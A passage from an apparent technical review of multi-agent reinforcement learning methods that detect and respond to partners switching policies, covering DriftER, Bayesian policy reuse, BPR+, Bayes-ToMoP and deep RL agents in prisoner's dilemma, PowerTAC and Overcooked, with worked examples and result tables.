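| Perfect agent | 2.32 | 2.33 |
| R-MAX# combined with MDP-CL | 2.05 | 2.09 |
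| MDP-CL with added exploration | 1.94 | 2.05 |
| MDP-CL | 1.70 | 1.84 |
| R-MAX# | 1.69 | 1.73 |
| WoLF-PHC | 1.63 | 1.63 |

Hernandez-Leal and colleagues conclude that exploring for changes helps, and the results for the two versions of MDP-CL support this. But R-MAX# on its own scored below plain MDP-CL, which does not look for hidden changes. One reason may be that R-MAX# stops updating an entry after *m* observations, even if it uses that entry in every round. When a cooperative partner starts to defect openly, the agent can go on cooperating until the entry expires. Adding MDP-CL's comparison to R-MAX# lets the agent react to open changes sooner.

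An agent that played Pavlov throughout and learned nothing would average about 1.9 points on these payoffs, and only the top two learning programs in the table match or beat that. Such an agent would cooperate with a Pavlov partner, and with a tit-for-tat partner unless an earlier phase of defection had disrupted their play.

Exploration can also disrupt successful cooperation. In another test, the partner mixed tit-for-tat and Pavlov both before and after its switch, so the agent's best policy stayed the same. R-max, which never rechecks, earned 2.91 points per round in one such pairing. R-MAX# earned 2.75 with *τ* = 250 and 2.37 with *τ* = 100.

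### DriftER: watching for wrong predictions

*Detecting Switches Against Non-Stationary Opponents* (Hernandez-Leal, Zhan and colleagues, 2017) describes DriftER, which learns a model in the same way as MDP-CL but checks it without waiting for a second model. In every round, DriftER predicts what will happen next and records whether it was right. It then estimates its error rate with a 95% confidence interval. The upper end of the interval falls as correct predictions accumulate and rises after wrong ones. If it rises *n* times in a row, DriftER discards its model and starts learning again. DriftER also keeps exploring after it has found a good policy.

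The guarantee for choosing *n* assumes that the partner does not switch while DriftER is learning, and that the partner makes a mistake or explores with probability at most *ε* per round. A run of *n* accidental errors then has a probability of at most *ε*ⁿ. To keep this at most *δ*, *n* must be at least ln *δ*/ln *ε*, which is three for *ε* = 0.1 and *δ* = 0.001. With *n* of this order, the theorem guarantees that an alarm is correct with probability 1 − *δ*, but it does not limit how long a real change can go undetected.

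This matters when the partner changes only partly. Suppose again that a partner's cooperation rate drops from 90% to 50%, while DriftER predicts cooperation every time. If the alarm requires three wrong predictions in a row, a false alarm occurs about once in 1,100 rounds and the real change takes about 14 rounds to detect. CUSUM has about the same estimated delay at a similar false-alarm rate. If the alarm requires six wrong predictions in a row (*n* = 6), false alarms fall to about one in 1.1 million rounds, but the delay rises to 126 rounds, compared with 27 for CUSUM at one false alarm per million. DriftER takes longer because a single correct prediction restarts its count, whereas CUSUM keeps most of the evidence it has collected.

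An earlier version of DriftER avoids part of this problem by requiring the error bound to rise in only *m* of the last *n* steps. Hernandez-Leal, Zhan and colleagues give the full account of the method in *Efficiently detecting switches against non-stationary opponents* (2017), and report that DriftER outperformed earlier algorithms in the prisoner's dilemma as well as in PowerTAC.

### An energy market with a changing rival

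PowerTAC is a simulated electricity market in which competing brokers buy energy wholesale and sell it to customers. Hernandez-Leal and colleagues tested DriftER and MDP-CL against a scripted broker that at first never offered more than 20 for energy and later raised its limit to 34. The combined demand of the learning agent and the scripted broker exceeded the producers' supply. Before the switch, the agent could outbid the broker by offering 25, 30 or 35, but afterward only 35 was high enough.

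Each program learned for 25 timeslots, each representing an hour. The experimenters chose this length after trying several with TacTex, the winner of the 2013 PowerTAC competition. Its predictions were 55% accurate after 5 timeslots of learning and 68% accurate after 25, and longer periods brought no improvement.

In ten games of 250 timeslots, the rival switched at timeslot 100:

| | MDP-CL | DriftER |
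|---|---|---|
| Timeslots to detect the switch | 85.0 ± 55.0 | 33.2 ± 13.6 |
| Accuracy of predictions | 57.6% ± 28.6 | 67.6% ± 21.2 |
| Energy traded | 2.9 ± 1.3 | 4.4 ± 0.5 |

DriftER detected the change faster and more consistently than MDP-CL. MDP-CL compared its models only every 25 timeslots, so it could not have detected the change before timeslot 125, and on average it took much longer. The experimenters had chosen MDP-CL's threshold for the best accuracy, so poor tuning does not obviously explain the difference.

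Faster detection did not bring higher profits. In the full market, DriftER's average profit was 253.0 and MDP-CL's was 261.3. With noise, meaning that the rival's bids varied at random around each limit, they averaged 255.9 and 260.1. These gaps are small compared with the spread between games, which was about 40 for DriftER and 66 to 75 for MDP-CL. DriftER did better than MDP-CL relative to the rival, which in the noisy version earned 229.0 against DriftER and 305.6 against MDP-CL. TacTex, which cannot detect a switch, earned 219.0 without noise and 198.0 with it.

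The PowerTAC results show that detection can work in a more complicated setting than a two-action game. But the agent and its rival compete for the same energy, so the results provide little evidence about cooperation. The second test of R-MAX# used the bargaining game, not PowerTAC.

### The Switching Agent Model and its successor

Rewards can be a poor guide to a partner's policy, especially when they are rare. *Learning Against Non-Stationary Agents with Opponent Modeling & Deep Reinforcement Learning*, by Everett and Roberts, introduces the Switching Agent Model, which uses the partner's actions instead. It keeps a running total of how far those actions depart from the policy it currently attributes to the partner, and infers a switch when the total passes a threshold. The total has to decay over time, or ordinary variation would eventually push it past the threshold.

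According to Mridul, Khan and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Opponent Policy Detection in Multi-Agent MDPs*, the original model left this decay undefined and suited only partners that choose their actions without randomness. Their extension, OPS-DeMo, updates the running error for each candidate policy as follows:

new error = max(0, old error + (1 − *p*) − *d*), where *d* = *αe*₁ + (1 − *α*)*e*₀.

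Here *p* is the probability that the candidate policy gave to the action the partner took, *e*₁ is the average value of 1 − *p* if the partner follows that policy, and *e*₀ is the average if the partner acts at random. The program also caps the error at the alarm threshold. *α*, between 0 and 1, sets how strict the test is.

For a policy that cooperates 90% of the time, *e*₁ is 0.18 and *e*₀ is 0.5. With *α* = 0.9, each defection adds 0.69 to the error and each cooperative move subtracts 0.11, so the error tends to rise when the partner cooperates less than 86% of the time. With *α* = 0.99, this threshold is just under 90%, so the program can detect smaller changes, but chance variation is more likely to cause a false detection.

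Mridul and colleagues tested OPS-DeMo on a 10 × 10 grid where two predators had up to 40 steps to catch two prey, one each. One predator followed a script and changed its target every 100 steps. The agent controlled the other predator and had to work out which prey to leave to its partner. It gained 100 points when the pair caught both prey and lost points for delays and collisions. Over 25 runs of 1,000 episodes, OPS-DeMo averaged 89.97 points per episode, with a standard deviation of 18.79. An agent trained with PPO, a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm, averaged 60.14, with a standard deviation of 53.02.

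The comparison favours OPS-DeMo in two ways. OPS-DeMo started with both of the partner's policies and a trained response to each. The PPO agent had trained with a switching partner, but it observed only the current state of the grid, not the partner's recent moves. Some of the gap may therefore come from these advantages rather than from the detection rule. Mridul and colleagues left the original Switching Agent Model out of the comparison because its decay was undefined. They also found that OPS-DeMo identified its partner's policy correctly more often with a higher *α*, despite the added risk of false alarms.

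### The price of starting again

The three relearning programs pay for a switch in different ways:

| Program | What limits its speed | Source of needless relearning | What it relearns |
|---|---|---|---|
| MDP-CL | Waits up to *w* rounds for a comparison | Models built from too few rounds | Everything |
| DriftER | Needs errors in several rounds | A run of accidental errors | Everything |
| R-MAX# | Waits up to *τ* rounds for an entry to expire | Entries expire even if nothing has changed | One entry at a time |

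A false alarm can lose as many points as a long delay in detecting a real switch. Suppose MDP-CL is cooperating with a tit-for-tat partner, wrongly detects a switch and moves at random for 30 rounds. It earns about 2 points a round instead of 3, so it loses about 30 points. Failing to notice that a constant defector has become a tit-for-tat player loses 2 points a round, so the false alarm loses about as much as 15 rounds of delay. OPS-DeMo avoids most of this loss because it already has a response prepared, but it cannot learn a response to a policy it has never seen.

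Relearning takes longer when the agent remembers more rounds, because an agent that remembers two rounds instead of one has 32 entries to fill instead of eight. Hernandez-Leal and colleagues tested both versions of R-MAX# with a partner that changed from tit-for-two-tats to tit-for-tat. With *τ* = 250, the version with one round of memory earned 2.86 points per round and the version with two earned 2.58. When the partner started with a policy that retaliates only after three defections in a row, the version with two rounds did better, earning 2.83 points compared with 2.73, because it could represent more of the partner's behavior, which made up for the slower learning.

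### Partners that hold still to be modelled

All these programs need the partner to keep its policy long enough for them to learn it and then benefit from what they learned. Hernandez-Leal and colleagues name this as a limitation of both MDP-CL and DriftER. In PowerTAC, DriftER needed about 33 timeslots to detect the switch and 25 more to relearn, so its model was outdated or unfinished for about 58 timeslots. MDP-CL needed about 110. A rival that switched every 50 timeslots would usually switch again before either program had learned its new policy.

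DiGiovanni and Tewari prove a stronger result for a program that compares how often the partner takes each action in successive stretches of play, and resets its beliefs when the difference is large. Its regret grows roughly with the square root of the product of the number of rounds and the number of phases in which the partner's policy stays fixed, which is close to the best possible. The result still requires phases long enough for learning, and successive policies that differ enough for the test to tell them apart. *DAL* (Gerogiannis, Huang and colleagues, 2025) applies the same approach to bandit problems by adding a change detector to any learning algorithm built for unchanging rewards.

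A scripted partner also switches when its script dictates, even if the agent has just moved at random for 25 rounds to model it. A real partner might take those moves as a betrayal and change its policy. If that partner is unforgiving, the agent's new model will correctly predict constant defection, but the agent's own exploration will have caused it. Hernandez-Leal and colleagues acknowledge that exploratory moves can provoke a switch, but their experiments exclude partners that learn.

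DiGiovanni and Tewari's regret bound has the same gap. It does not cover policy regret, because they take the partner's sequence of policies as given. Loftin and Oliehoek (2022) proved in *On the Impossibility of Learning to Cooperate with Adaptive Partner Strategies* that no learning algorithm can reliably learn to cooperate with adaptive partners without restrictive assumptions about how those partners learn.

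## Simulations with scripted switches: agents that choose from stored policies

MDP-CL discards what it has learned after every change, even if the partner has gone back to a policy that the program learned earlier. An agent can avoid this by keeping a policy library, a set of policies that each suit a known type of partner. After a change, it only has to work out which type it is facing.

*Bayesian Policy Reuse* (Rosman, Hawasly and Ramamoorthy, 2015) sets out a method for choosing from stored policies when there is too little time to learn from scratch. In one example, a bank's telephone system has to find out which of 20 speech models suits a caller before the caller gives up.

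### Bayesian policy reuse

The agent prepares by playing every policy in its library with every known type of partner. It uses the results to build a performance model, *P*(*U* | *τ*, *π*), which gives the probability of each total reward *U* when the agent uses policy *π* with a partner of type *τ*. It also builds an observation model, *P*(*σ* | *τ*, *π*), for some signal *σ* that is related to the reward and observable during play. If the signal is the total reward itself, the two models are the same.

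During play, the agent keeps a belief *β*(*τ*), the probability it currently gives to each type. In each episode it chooses a policy, plays it to the end, observes the signal and updates the belief by Bayes' rule:

*β*ₜ(*τ*) = *P*(*σ*ₜ | *τ*, *π*ₜ) *β*ₜ₋₁(*τ*) / Σ *P*(*σ*ₜ | *τ*′, *π*ₜ) *β*ₜ₋₁(*τ*′),

where the sum runs over all known types *τ*′. A type gains belief if it made the signal more likely than the other types did, on average.

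The simplest way to choose the next policy is to take the one with the highest expected reward, Σ *β*(*τ*) *E*[*U* | *τ*, *π*]. Suppose the agent plays ten-round prisoner's dilemmas with a partner that either plays tit-for-tat or always defects, and its library holds two policies:

| Agent's policy | Points with tit-for-tat | Points with a defector |
|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | 30 | 0 |
| Always defect | 14 | 10 |

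If *b* is the probability the agent assigns to "defector", cooperating earns an expected 30(1 − *b*) points and defecting earns 14(1 − *b*) + 10*b*. Cooperating is better when *b* is below 16/26, or about 62%.

This rule never chooses a policy in order to learn from it, so Rosman and colleagues tested six alternatives in a simulated wildlife reserve. A drone searches the reserve for poachers, who may be at any of 68 locations. Four are hilltops, from which the drone gets a weak signal about a large area, so flying there can be informative even if the poachers are elsewhere.

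The best rule picks the policy most likely to beat the highest average reward that the agent can currently expect. Three others settled on an answer in about 15 episodes, roughly a quarter of the number needed to try every location. One draws a type at random, in proportion to the agent's belief in each type, and plays the best response to it. Another penalises policies that would leave the agent uncertain, and the third estimates how much each policy would improve the next choice. Two rules had not settled after 50 episodes. One chooses a random policy 30% of the time, and the other picks the policy most likely to reach a target reward that the designer has to set. The comparison averaged over only ten random tasks, and the results varied widely between them.

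Rosman and colleagues also compared the best rule with UCB1, a standard bandit algorithm, and UCB1 took longer to find the right location. After each episode, UCB1 updates its estimate only for the policy it just used, whereas a Bayesian update changes the agent's expectations for every policy in the library.

How quickly the agent identifies a type also depends on the signal it receives. In 1,000 simulated calls to the bank, the system did best when it could follow the caller's moods from "frustrated" to "annoyed" to "angry". It did less well with only the reward at each step, and worst with only the final outcome, but it eventually found the right speech model with all three signals.

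### Why a certain agent reacts late

Suppose accidents make the ten-round games less predictable. When the agent cooperates, it gets a poor result in 80% of games with a defector and in 5% of games with a tit-for-tat player. A poor result is then 16 times likelier under "defector". If the agent starts with a 1% belief in "defector", one poor result raises it to

0.80 × 0.01 / (0.80 × 0.01 + 0.05 × 0.99) = 13.9%.

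A second poor result takes the belief past one half, but an agent that starts from one in a million needs five:

| Poor results in a row | Belief starting at 1% | Belief starting at one in a million |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13.9% | 0.0016% |
| 2 | 72.1% | 0.026% |
| 3 | 97.6% | 0.41% |
| 4 | 99.8% | 6.2% |
| 5 | 99.99% | 51.2% |

The agent should keep cooperating until the belief reaches 62%, so it would start defecting after two poor results in the first case and six in the second.

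The agent becomes this certain quickly. A good result is 4.75 times more likely with tit-for-tat (95% versus 20%), so an agent that starts out undecided falls below a 1% belief in "defector" after three good results and below one in a million after nine. The more good results the agent has seen, the longer it takes to react when the partner starts defecting. After a hundred in a row, it would take 57 consecutive poor results to bring the belief in "defector" back above one half.

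If a partner never changes type, bad luck is the best explanation for ten poor results after a hundred good ones. This reasoning doesn't apply to a partner that can switch.

A simple remedy is to set a floor on every belief. If the belief in "defector" can never fall below 1%, two poor results in a row always raise it above one half, however long the players have cooperated. With two types, this is equivalent to the CUSUM test, with the floor corresponding to the test's reset of the running total to zero. A 1% floor corresponds to an alarm threshold of ln 99, or 4.6. The floor also causes the usual false alarms, since a tit-for-tat partner will produce two poor results in a row by accident about once in 400 games. A floor of one in a million would make false alarms at least a million games apart on average, but the agent would again need five poor results.

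### BPR+: switching partners and new types

*Identifying and Tracking Switching, Non-Stationary Opponents* (Hernandez-Leal, Taylor and colleagues, 2016) adapted the method to partners that switch policies. Its program, BPR+, adds a small amount to every belief after each update so that none can reach zero. If the agent then rescales the beliefs to add up to one, the calculation is the same as the sharing step in the fixed-share algorithm.

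A floor does not help when only a probe can reveal the change, as when a defector switches to tit-for-tat during mutual defection. This is called shadowing. BPR+ therefore keeps exploring, and explores more when its recent rewards are low. In the prisoner's dilemma, this means it probes mostly during mutual defection, when a cooperative move loses at most one point, and rarely during successful cooperation.

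The main test used games of 100 rounds in which the partner switched halfway and a lone defector earned 4 points instead of 5. BPR+ knew all the partner's policies but not when the switch would come. Its main rival was a version of MDP-CL with the same list of policies, which moves at random until one of them fits perfectly. The scores are average points per round over 100 games:

| Partner's switch | Perfect agent | BPR+ | BPR+ without exploration | MDP-CL with known policies | WoLF-PHC |
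|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defector to tit-for-tat | 2.00 | 1.67 | 0.99 | 1.29 | 1.09 |
| Defector to Pavlov | 2.00 | 1.93 | 1.98 | 1.75 | 1.47 |
| Tit-for-tat to defector | 2.00 | 1.90 | 1.95 | 1.65 | 1.34 |
| Pavlov to defector | 2.00 | 1.92 | 1.97 | 1.70 | 1.51 |
| Average of all six switches tested | 2.33 | 2.23 | 2.15 | 2.00 | 1.60 |

When the partner switched from tit-for-tat to defection, BPR+ detected the change within 3 rounds, while MDP-CL took more than 30 to return to its best score. Both had the same information, so the difference comes from how they used it. BPR+ plays sensible policies while identifying its partner, whereas MDP-CL has to move at random.

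Exploration lowered BPR+'s score by about 5 points per game in three of the four switches shown and raised it by 68 in the fourth, from defection to tit-for-tat. Hernandez-Leal and colleagues designed the exploration rule with that fourth switch in mind, so these results may overstate the benefit of exploring. Even in that switch, BPR+ finished 33 points behind the perfect agent, as much as it would lose by missing 16 rounds of cooperation.

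BPR+ can also add new types to its library. For each known type, it averages the probabilities of the last few rewards under that type. If the average is below a threshold for every type, it treats the partner as a new type. It then explores, builds a table of the partner's responses as MDP-CL does, and calculates the best response. It uses this table to simulate how its old policies would do with the new partner, and its stored tables to simulate how the new policy would do with the old types.

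In one test, BPR+ started with stored models of tit-for-tat and Pavlov but not of constant defection, and the partner changed its policy every 100 rounds. When the partner first began to defect, BPR+ needed about 60 rounds to recognise the policy as new and learn a response. When the partner returned to defection 200 rounds later, it needed about three.

The threshold for classing a partner as "new" was an average probability of 0.8 over seven rounds. The experimenters chose both numbers by trial, and these values suit partners that follow their policies exactly. If accidents reversed one move in ten, each expected reward would have a probability of 0.9 under the correct type, and a single accident would lower the seven-round average to 0.79. BPR+ could then start relearning a familiar partner as if it were new.

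BPR+'s advantage over MDP-CL shrinks in longer games. *A Bayesian Approach for Learning and Tracking Switching, Non-Stationary Opponents* (Hernandez-Leal, Rosman and colleagues, 2016) reports results for a partner that changed at random every 200 rounds. BPR+ averaged 2.24 points per round to MDP-CL's 2.18 when both were given the partner's policies, and 2.17 to 2.11 when neither was. Both programs spend most of a 200-round phase playing the right response, so finding it sooner adds little.

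Oddly, BPR+ came closer to the perfect agent's score when it started with no library (2.17 against 2.32) than when it had a complete one (2.24 against 2.53). The perfect agent's scores differ between the two tests, so the partners must have followed different sequences of policies. This means the comparison can't show how much a complete library helps.

### Signals that say more than the reward

In a common-payoff game, reward alone can be a poor guide to the partner's type. Suppose the partner follows one of five conventions and both players get nothing unless the agent picks the same one. A failed attempt rules out one convention and leaves the other four equally likely, so the agent needs three attempts on average. An agent that also watches the partner's moves might identify the convention after the first game.

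*A Deep Bayesian Policy Reuse Approach Against Non-Stationary Agents* (Zheng, Meng and colleagues, 2018) introduces deep BPR+, which infers the partner's type from both the rewards it receives and the partner's moves. The program trains a neural network to imitate the partner's recent moves, then measures the Kullback-Leibler divergence between this network and a stored imitation of each known type. It multiplies the usual Bayesian belief in each type by a number inversely proportional to that divergence, so belief shifts toward the types that play most like the partner. In one of the test games, two agents must each reach their own goal without colliding.

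In the reviews that NIPS published in 2018, one reviewer wrote that the extra term in Deep BPR+ "feels like a hack" and asked why the program did not simply apply Bayes' rule to the partner's moves. The two methods can produce very different odds. Suppose 50 observed moves diverge from one stored type by 0.1 per move and from another by 0.5. Bayes' rule would favour the first type by *e*^(50 × 0.4), or almost 500 million to one. Deep BPR+ would favour it by five to one, whether it had observed 5 moves or 5,000. The program therefore discards most of the evidence in the partner's moves, though some caution may be sensible because the stored types are only estimates.

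Deep BPR+ also combines the library's policies in a single neural network, which has shared layers for processing the game image and a separate output layer for each type of partner. When a new type appears, the program keeps the shared layers and trains a new output layer, which is faster than training a whole network from scratch.

Deep BPR+ uses the partner's moves as evidence but usually changes policy only between episodes. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Bayesian Policy Reuse with a Scalable Observation Model*, point out that waiting for the total reward is slow if episodes are long, and that very different situations can produce similar totals. For each known task, their agent fits a model of what usually follows each action. At every step, it checks how well each model predicts what just happened and can change policy immediately.

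This also makes the library easier to extend. With ten types and a policy for each, an ordinary performance model has 100 entries, and an eleventh type with its own policy adds 21 more. The step-by-step method needs only one new model, fitted to a small sample. In the tests reported in *Efficient Bayesian Policy Reuse with a Scalable Observation Model*, the agent's performance rose clearly when the sample grew from 100 steps to 200, but only slightly after that. In two of the simpler tasks, steering to a goal and balancing a pole, the agent in its first episode scored almost as well as the best stored policy.

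All those tasks involved a single agent, though. The method should carry over to partners whose moves have visible effects at every step, but it can't solve shadowing. If a partner behaves identically under two policies, observing each step can't distinguish them any better than observing the whole episode.

### Partners met one after another

When partners are replaced between games, the agent may have some idea of how long each one usually stays. Hernandez-Leal and Kaisers, in *Learning against sequential opponents in repeated stochastic games*, use this information to loosen the agent's beliefs when a replacement is due. During a game, their program updates its belief from the partner's moves. After the game it calculates

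new *β*(*τ*) = *q* *β*(*τ*) + (1 − *q*) × prior belief in *τ*,

where *q* is the probability that the next partner will be the same one. Suppose there are three types, each with a prior belief of one third, and the agent is almost certain that its partner is friendly. If *q* is one half, its belief in a hostile partner rises from nearly zero to about 17% before the next game begins. A fixed floor high enough to do the same would cause false alarms in every game.

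The experiment used a small grid with one goal worth 10 points and another worth 5. A friendly partner let the agent through to the larger reward, while a hostile one blocked the way. The partners alternated every ten games, and the agent did not see which one it had. After about 100 games of learning, the agent took the larger reward with friendly partners and the smaller one with hostile partners. Pepper, a similar agent with a single model for all partners, mostly took the smaller reward with both.

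The program was given the correct length of a partner's stay, ten games, give or take one. If a partner had left after five games, *q* would have been almost 1 at that point, and the agent would have reacted nearly as slowly as one without any floor. Hernandez-Leal and Kaisers describe the results as preliminary and propose testing more complex partners and other priors.

### Partners that choose from a library too

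Every partner so far has switched policies according to a script. A reviewer of deep BPR+ objected that such partners are not really players, since the agent could treat them as an environment that changes at random. A partner that also uses Bayesian policy reuse is a harder case, because it chooses its next policy in response to the agent's behavior.

Yang, Hao and colleagues (2018), in *Towards Efficient Detection and Optimal Response against Sophisticated Opponents*, designed Bayes-ToMoP for this case. In rock-paper-scissors, an agent that has often played rock can expect such a partner to conclude that it is facing a rock player and choose paper. Bayes-ToMoP anticipates this and plays scissors. It works as follows:

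1. It keeps an ordinary belief about the partner's policy, and a second belief about what the partner expects from the agent.
2. From the second belief it predicts which policy the partner will choose.
3. It multiplies its ordinary beliefs by 1 − *c* and adds *c* to the belief in the predicted policy, where *c* is its confidence in such predictions.
4. It plays the policy that suits the combined belief, then updates both beliefs and *c*.

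The program can't observe which policy the partner chose, so it uses its win rate to measure how accurate its predictions are. If its recent win rate holds steady or rises, *c* can rise from 0.3 to 0.79 in a single step with the settings used. If the rate falls to 70% or less, the program stops using the predictions, or resumes using them if it had already stopped. This lets it deal with simpler partners, whose choices don't depend on what they expect the agent to do.

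The programs won the following shares of their simulated soccer games, played on a 7 × 7 grid. DRON is a deep-learning program that blends several responses instead of choosing one.

| Program | Partner switches among fixed policies | Partner uses Bayesian policy reuse | Partner alternates between the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian policy reuse | 99.4% | 49.8% | 66.3% |
| Deep BPR+ | 99.5% | 71.6% | 78.9% |
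| DRON | 76.5% | 74.8% | 75.4% |
| Bayes-ToMoP | 98.2% | 99.8% | 98.5% |

Bayes-ToMoP does slightly worse with simple partners because it needs time to identify them as simple, but it gains far more with partners that reason about it. This advantage depends on reasoning at least one level further than the partner. When two copies of Bayes-ToMoP played each other, neither could gain an advantage.

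Yang and colleagues also give a theorem that if the partner plays a policy from the known library, Bayes-ToMoP identifies it with probability 1 and chooses a best response. They argue that the belief in the true policy keeps rising and must end at certainty, but they give no limit on how long this takes. The proof also relies on the agent playing a policy that earns different amounts with different types, so under shadowing the belief may not rise at all.

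The experiments also provide little evidence about cooperation, because every game had a winner and a loser. In a common-payoff game, thinking one step ahead could even be harmful. If two players have chosen conflicting conventions and each predicts that the other will switch, both keep their own and fail again.

### When the partner is not in the library

Bayes' rule divides all of an agent's belief among the types in its library, even if none of them is right, so the agent's certainty about one type is not evidence that the partner is in the library. Suppose the library contains one partner that cooperates 90% of the time and another that cooperates 10% of the time, but the real partner cooperates at random half the time. Each cooperative move multiplies the odds of the first type by nine, and each defection divides them by nine. After 100 rounds, one kind of move will typically outnumber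 the other by about ten, which makes the agent favour one of the two wrong types by 9¹⁰, or about 3.5 billion, to one.

Identifying the wrong type does no harm if the stored response to it still works well. Rosman and colleagues show this with a simulated golfer that has practised on holes at 110, 150, 170 and 220 yards and can judge only roughly where its ball lands. On a 179-yard hole, it overshoots by 35 yards with its first club. It then concludes that the hole resembles the 170-yard one and picks the best of its four clubs from the second shot on.

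Their definition of a type makes "near" precise. Two partners belong to the same type if every policy in the library earns the same with both, to within a margin *ε*. Treating one as the other can lose the agent at most *ε* compared with the best stored policy. Partners can therefore behave very differently and still count as close, while a small difference in behavior can matter a great deal. In the ten-round prisoner's dilemma, for example, one partner might copy the agent's moves, and another might cooperate until the agent defects and then defect for the rest of the game. A policy that always cooperates earns the same with both, but a policy that defects once and then goes back to cooperating can earn very different amounts.

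The guarantee depends on which policies are in the library. Rosman and colleagues measure regret against the best stored policy, so an agent whose only policy is constant defection has no regret with a tit-for-tat partner, although it earns 14 points in ten rounds and could earn 30. When they gave the drone's base station responses to only a random subset of the 68 locations, regret fell as the library grew or as the agent had more episodes to search it. They also assume that the agent's earlier experience covers the range of partners it will meet, but a partner that wants to exploit the agent has an incentive to look for a policy outside that range.

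Programs that can add new types partly avoid this problem. In the soccer game, Yang and colleagues had a partner switch at the 200th episode to a policy that no program had seen. A version of the method that could only choose among known types never learned to respond well, and neither did DRON. Bayes-ToMoP and BPR+ detected the change and eventually learned a good response. Deep BPR+ did better because it could build on its earlier policies.

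But these programs detect a new partner only when results are surprising or bad. Bayes-ToMoP does so only when its win rate drops below a threshold, so it would not look for a better response to a new partner that its old policies beat often enough. After detecting a new partner, the agent has to learn how to respond, and both BPR+ and Bayes-ToMoP assume that the partner keeps the same policy until the learning is finished. They therefore have the same limitation as MDP-CL when a partner's policy is not in the library.

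A list of types can't cover every way a partner might respond to the agent. *Deep Interactive Bayesian Reinforcement Learning via Meta-Learning* (2021) notes that exact Bayesian updating is practical when the setting is small, partners do not react to the history of play, and the prior is easy to compute with. It replaces the list with a neural network that learns to summarise what the agent has seen of its partner. The summary includes a part that can change at every step, such as a count of how often others have cooperated.

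## Deep reinforcement learning agents tested with drifting or swapped partners

With a policy library, a designer must decide which types of partner to prepare for. In deep reinforcement learning, a neural network can instead learn from play how to respond to different partners. But it learns only what its training rewards, and the usual training never rewards detecting that a partner has changed.

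### One partner per episode

Ahmad, Nakisa and Rastgoo (2026), in *Adaptive Human–AI Coordination via Hierarchical Action Disentanglement*, describe a typical setup for the cooking game Overcooked. At the start of each training episode, the program draws a partner at random from a set of previously trained ones. The agent doesn't know which partner it has, but that partner keeps the same policy until the episode ends. Training looks for the policy *π* with the highest

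*J*(*π*) = average over partners *p* of *J*(*π* | *p*),

where *J*(*π* | *p*) is the expected reward from an episode played entirely with partner *p*. No episode contains two partners, so an agent gets no credit for what it would do if its partner changed halfway through.

This training can teach an agent to ignore a change. Suppose some partners fetch onions and others serve soup, and each occasionally does the other job by accident. Early in the episode, the agent has to work out which kind of partner it has. Later, an odd move is almost certainly an accident, because partners in training never change jobs during an episode. An agent that learned this task perfectly would react late to a real change, as Bayesian policy reuse does without a floor on its beliefs.

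Ahmad and colleagues' agent can adapt during an episode. One network picks a "skill", another chooses actions for that skill, and a termination rule decides when to pick a new one. They note that a partner's preferences can change within an episode. In training, though, the agent has reason to change skills only when the task progresses or when it learns more about the same partner. Ordinary test scores may not reveal this problem because, as Hu and colleagues observe, researchers often evaluate multi-agent methods under fixed conditions that match the methods' assumptions.

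### Recognising defection in a richer game

An agent playing the prisoner's dilemma can see at once whether its partner has defected, but in a video game, cooperation and defection are long sequences of movements. Lerer and Peysakhovich (2018), in *Maintaining cooperation in complex social dilemmas using deep reinforcement learning*, built a version of tit-for-tat for such games. In Coins, one of their test games, two players collect coins of two colours on a 5 × 5 board. A player earns 1 point for any coin, but if the coin is the other player's colour, the other player loses 2 points.

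The agent first learns two policies by playing against copies of itself. It learns a cooperative policy by maximising the two players' combined score, and a defecting policy by maximising its own. It then plays as follows:

1. It starts with the cooperative policy and watches each of the partner's moves.
2. If a move differs from the cooperative one, the agent simulates the game many times from both moves, with both players cooperating afterwards. The difference in the partner's average score is the partner's gain from that move.
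3. It adds these gains to a running balance.
4. When the balance passes a threshold, it plays the defecting policy for *k* steps, with *k* large enough for the partner to lose more than *α* times what it gained (*α* is greater than 1).
5. It sets the balance back to zero and returns to cooperation.

In the prisoner's dilemma with the usual payoffs, a partner gains 2 points by defecting on a cooperator and loses 2 points in each round of mutual defection, relative to mutual cooperation. With *α* = 1.5 and a threshold below 2, the agent punishes each defection for two rounds. A constant defector then earns 5, 1 and 1 points in each three-round cycle, an average of 2.33, compared with 3 for cooperating. If the partner cooperates for fifty rounds and then defects for fifty, the agent scores 183 points, compared with 199 for tit-for-tat and 150 for an unconditional cooperator. It scores less than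 tit-for-tat because it cooperates again every third round while the partner is defecting.

These offers also serve as probes, so the agent would soon detect it if a constant defector started cooperating unconditionally. The same settings fail with a partner that switches to tit-for-tat. When the agent returns to cooperation, the partner is still copying its last punishment, which the agent treats as a new defection and punishes again. The two players repeat this cycle indefinitely, averaging 2 points each instead of 3. A threshold of 3 would make the agent tolerate one retaliation and restore cooperation, but it would also give a real defector two free defections before each punishment.

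Lerer and Peysakhovich compared the agent with three others in Coins. One of these, a "grim trigger" agent, defects for the rest of the game once its partner makes a move that differs from its own cooperative policy. The second column of scores below is each agent's score with a defector, minus what a defector would have earned with the same partner. The third is how much more a partner earns with the agent by always cooperating than by always defecting.

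| Agent | Score with its own copy | Relative score with a defector | Partner's gain from cooperating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperates | 68 | −58 | −41 |
| Always defects | 2 | 0 | −58 |
| Grim trigger | 2 | 0 | −59 |
| Conditional cooperator | 63 | −16 | 33 |

Only the conditional cooperator made cooperation the better choice for its partner. It did so again in a version of the video game Pong where each time a player scores a point, the other player loses two. Grim trigger did no better than constant defection because it treats any difference in the players' moves as a betrayal, and so it kept mistaking cooperation for betrayal when both players cooperated but moved differently. The conditional cooperator avoids this mistake by judging moves by how much the partner gains from them. A new partner trained against it in Coins learned to cooperate.

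No partner in the tournament was scripted to change its policy partway through a game. The agent's design suggests that it would respond to such a change, but these scores don't measure how quickly it would respond or how much its performance would suffer.

### A partner that alternates between cooperation and defection

Wang, Hao and colleagues (2018) tested a partner that changed in *Towards Cooperation in Sequential Prisoner's Dilemmas*. Their agent also starts from a cooperative and a defecting policy, but it can mix them in any proportion. For example, a cooperation degree of 0.7 gives the cooperative policy 70% of the weight. A neural network with memory estimates the partner's degree of cooperation from recent play, and the agent sets its own degree slightly higher. Two copies of the agent can therefore raise each other from defection to full cooperation, while a partner that always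 defects gains little from the extra cooperation.

In the Apple-Pear game, one player prefers apples and the other prefers pears. Each earns 1 point for its favourite fruit and 0.5 for the other, and loses 0.01 per move. Cooperating means leaving the other player's favourite alone. In Fruit Gathering, both players collect apples and can fire a beam at each other. Two hits remove a player from the game for 20 frames. The detector relies mainly on how often the partner fires.

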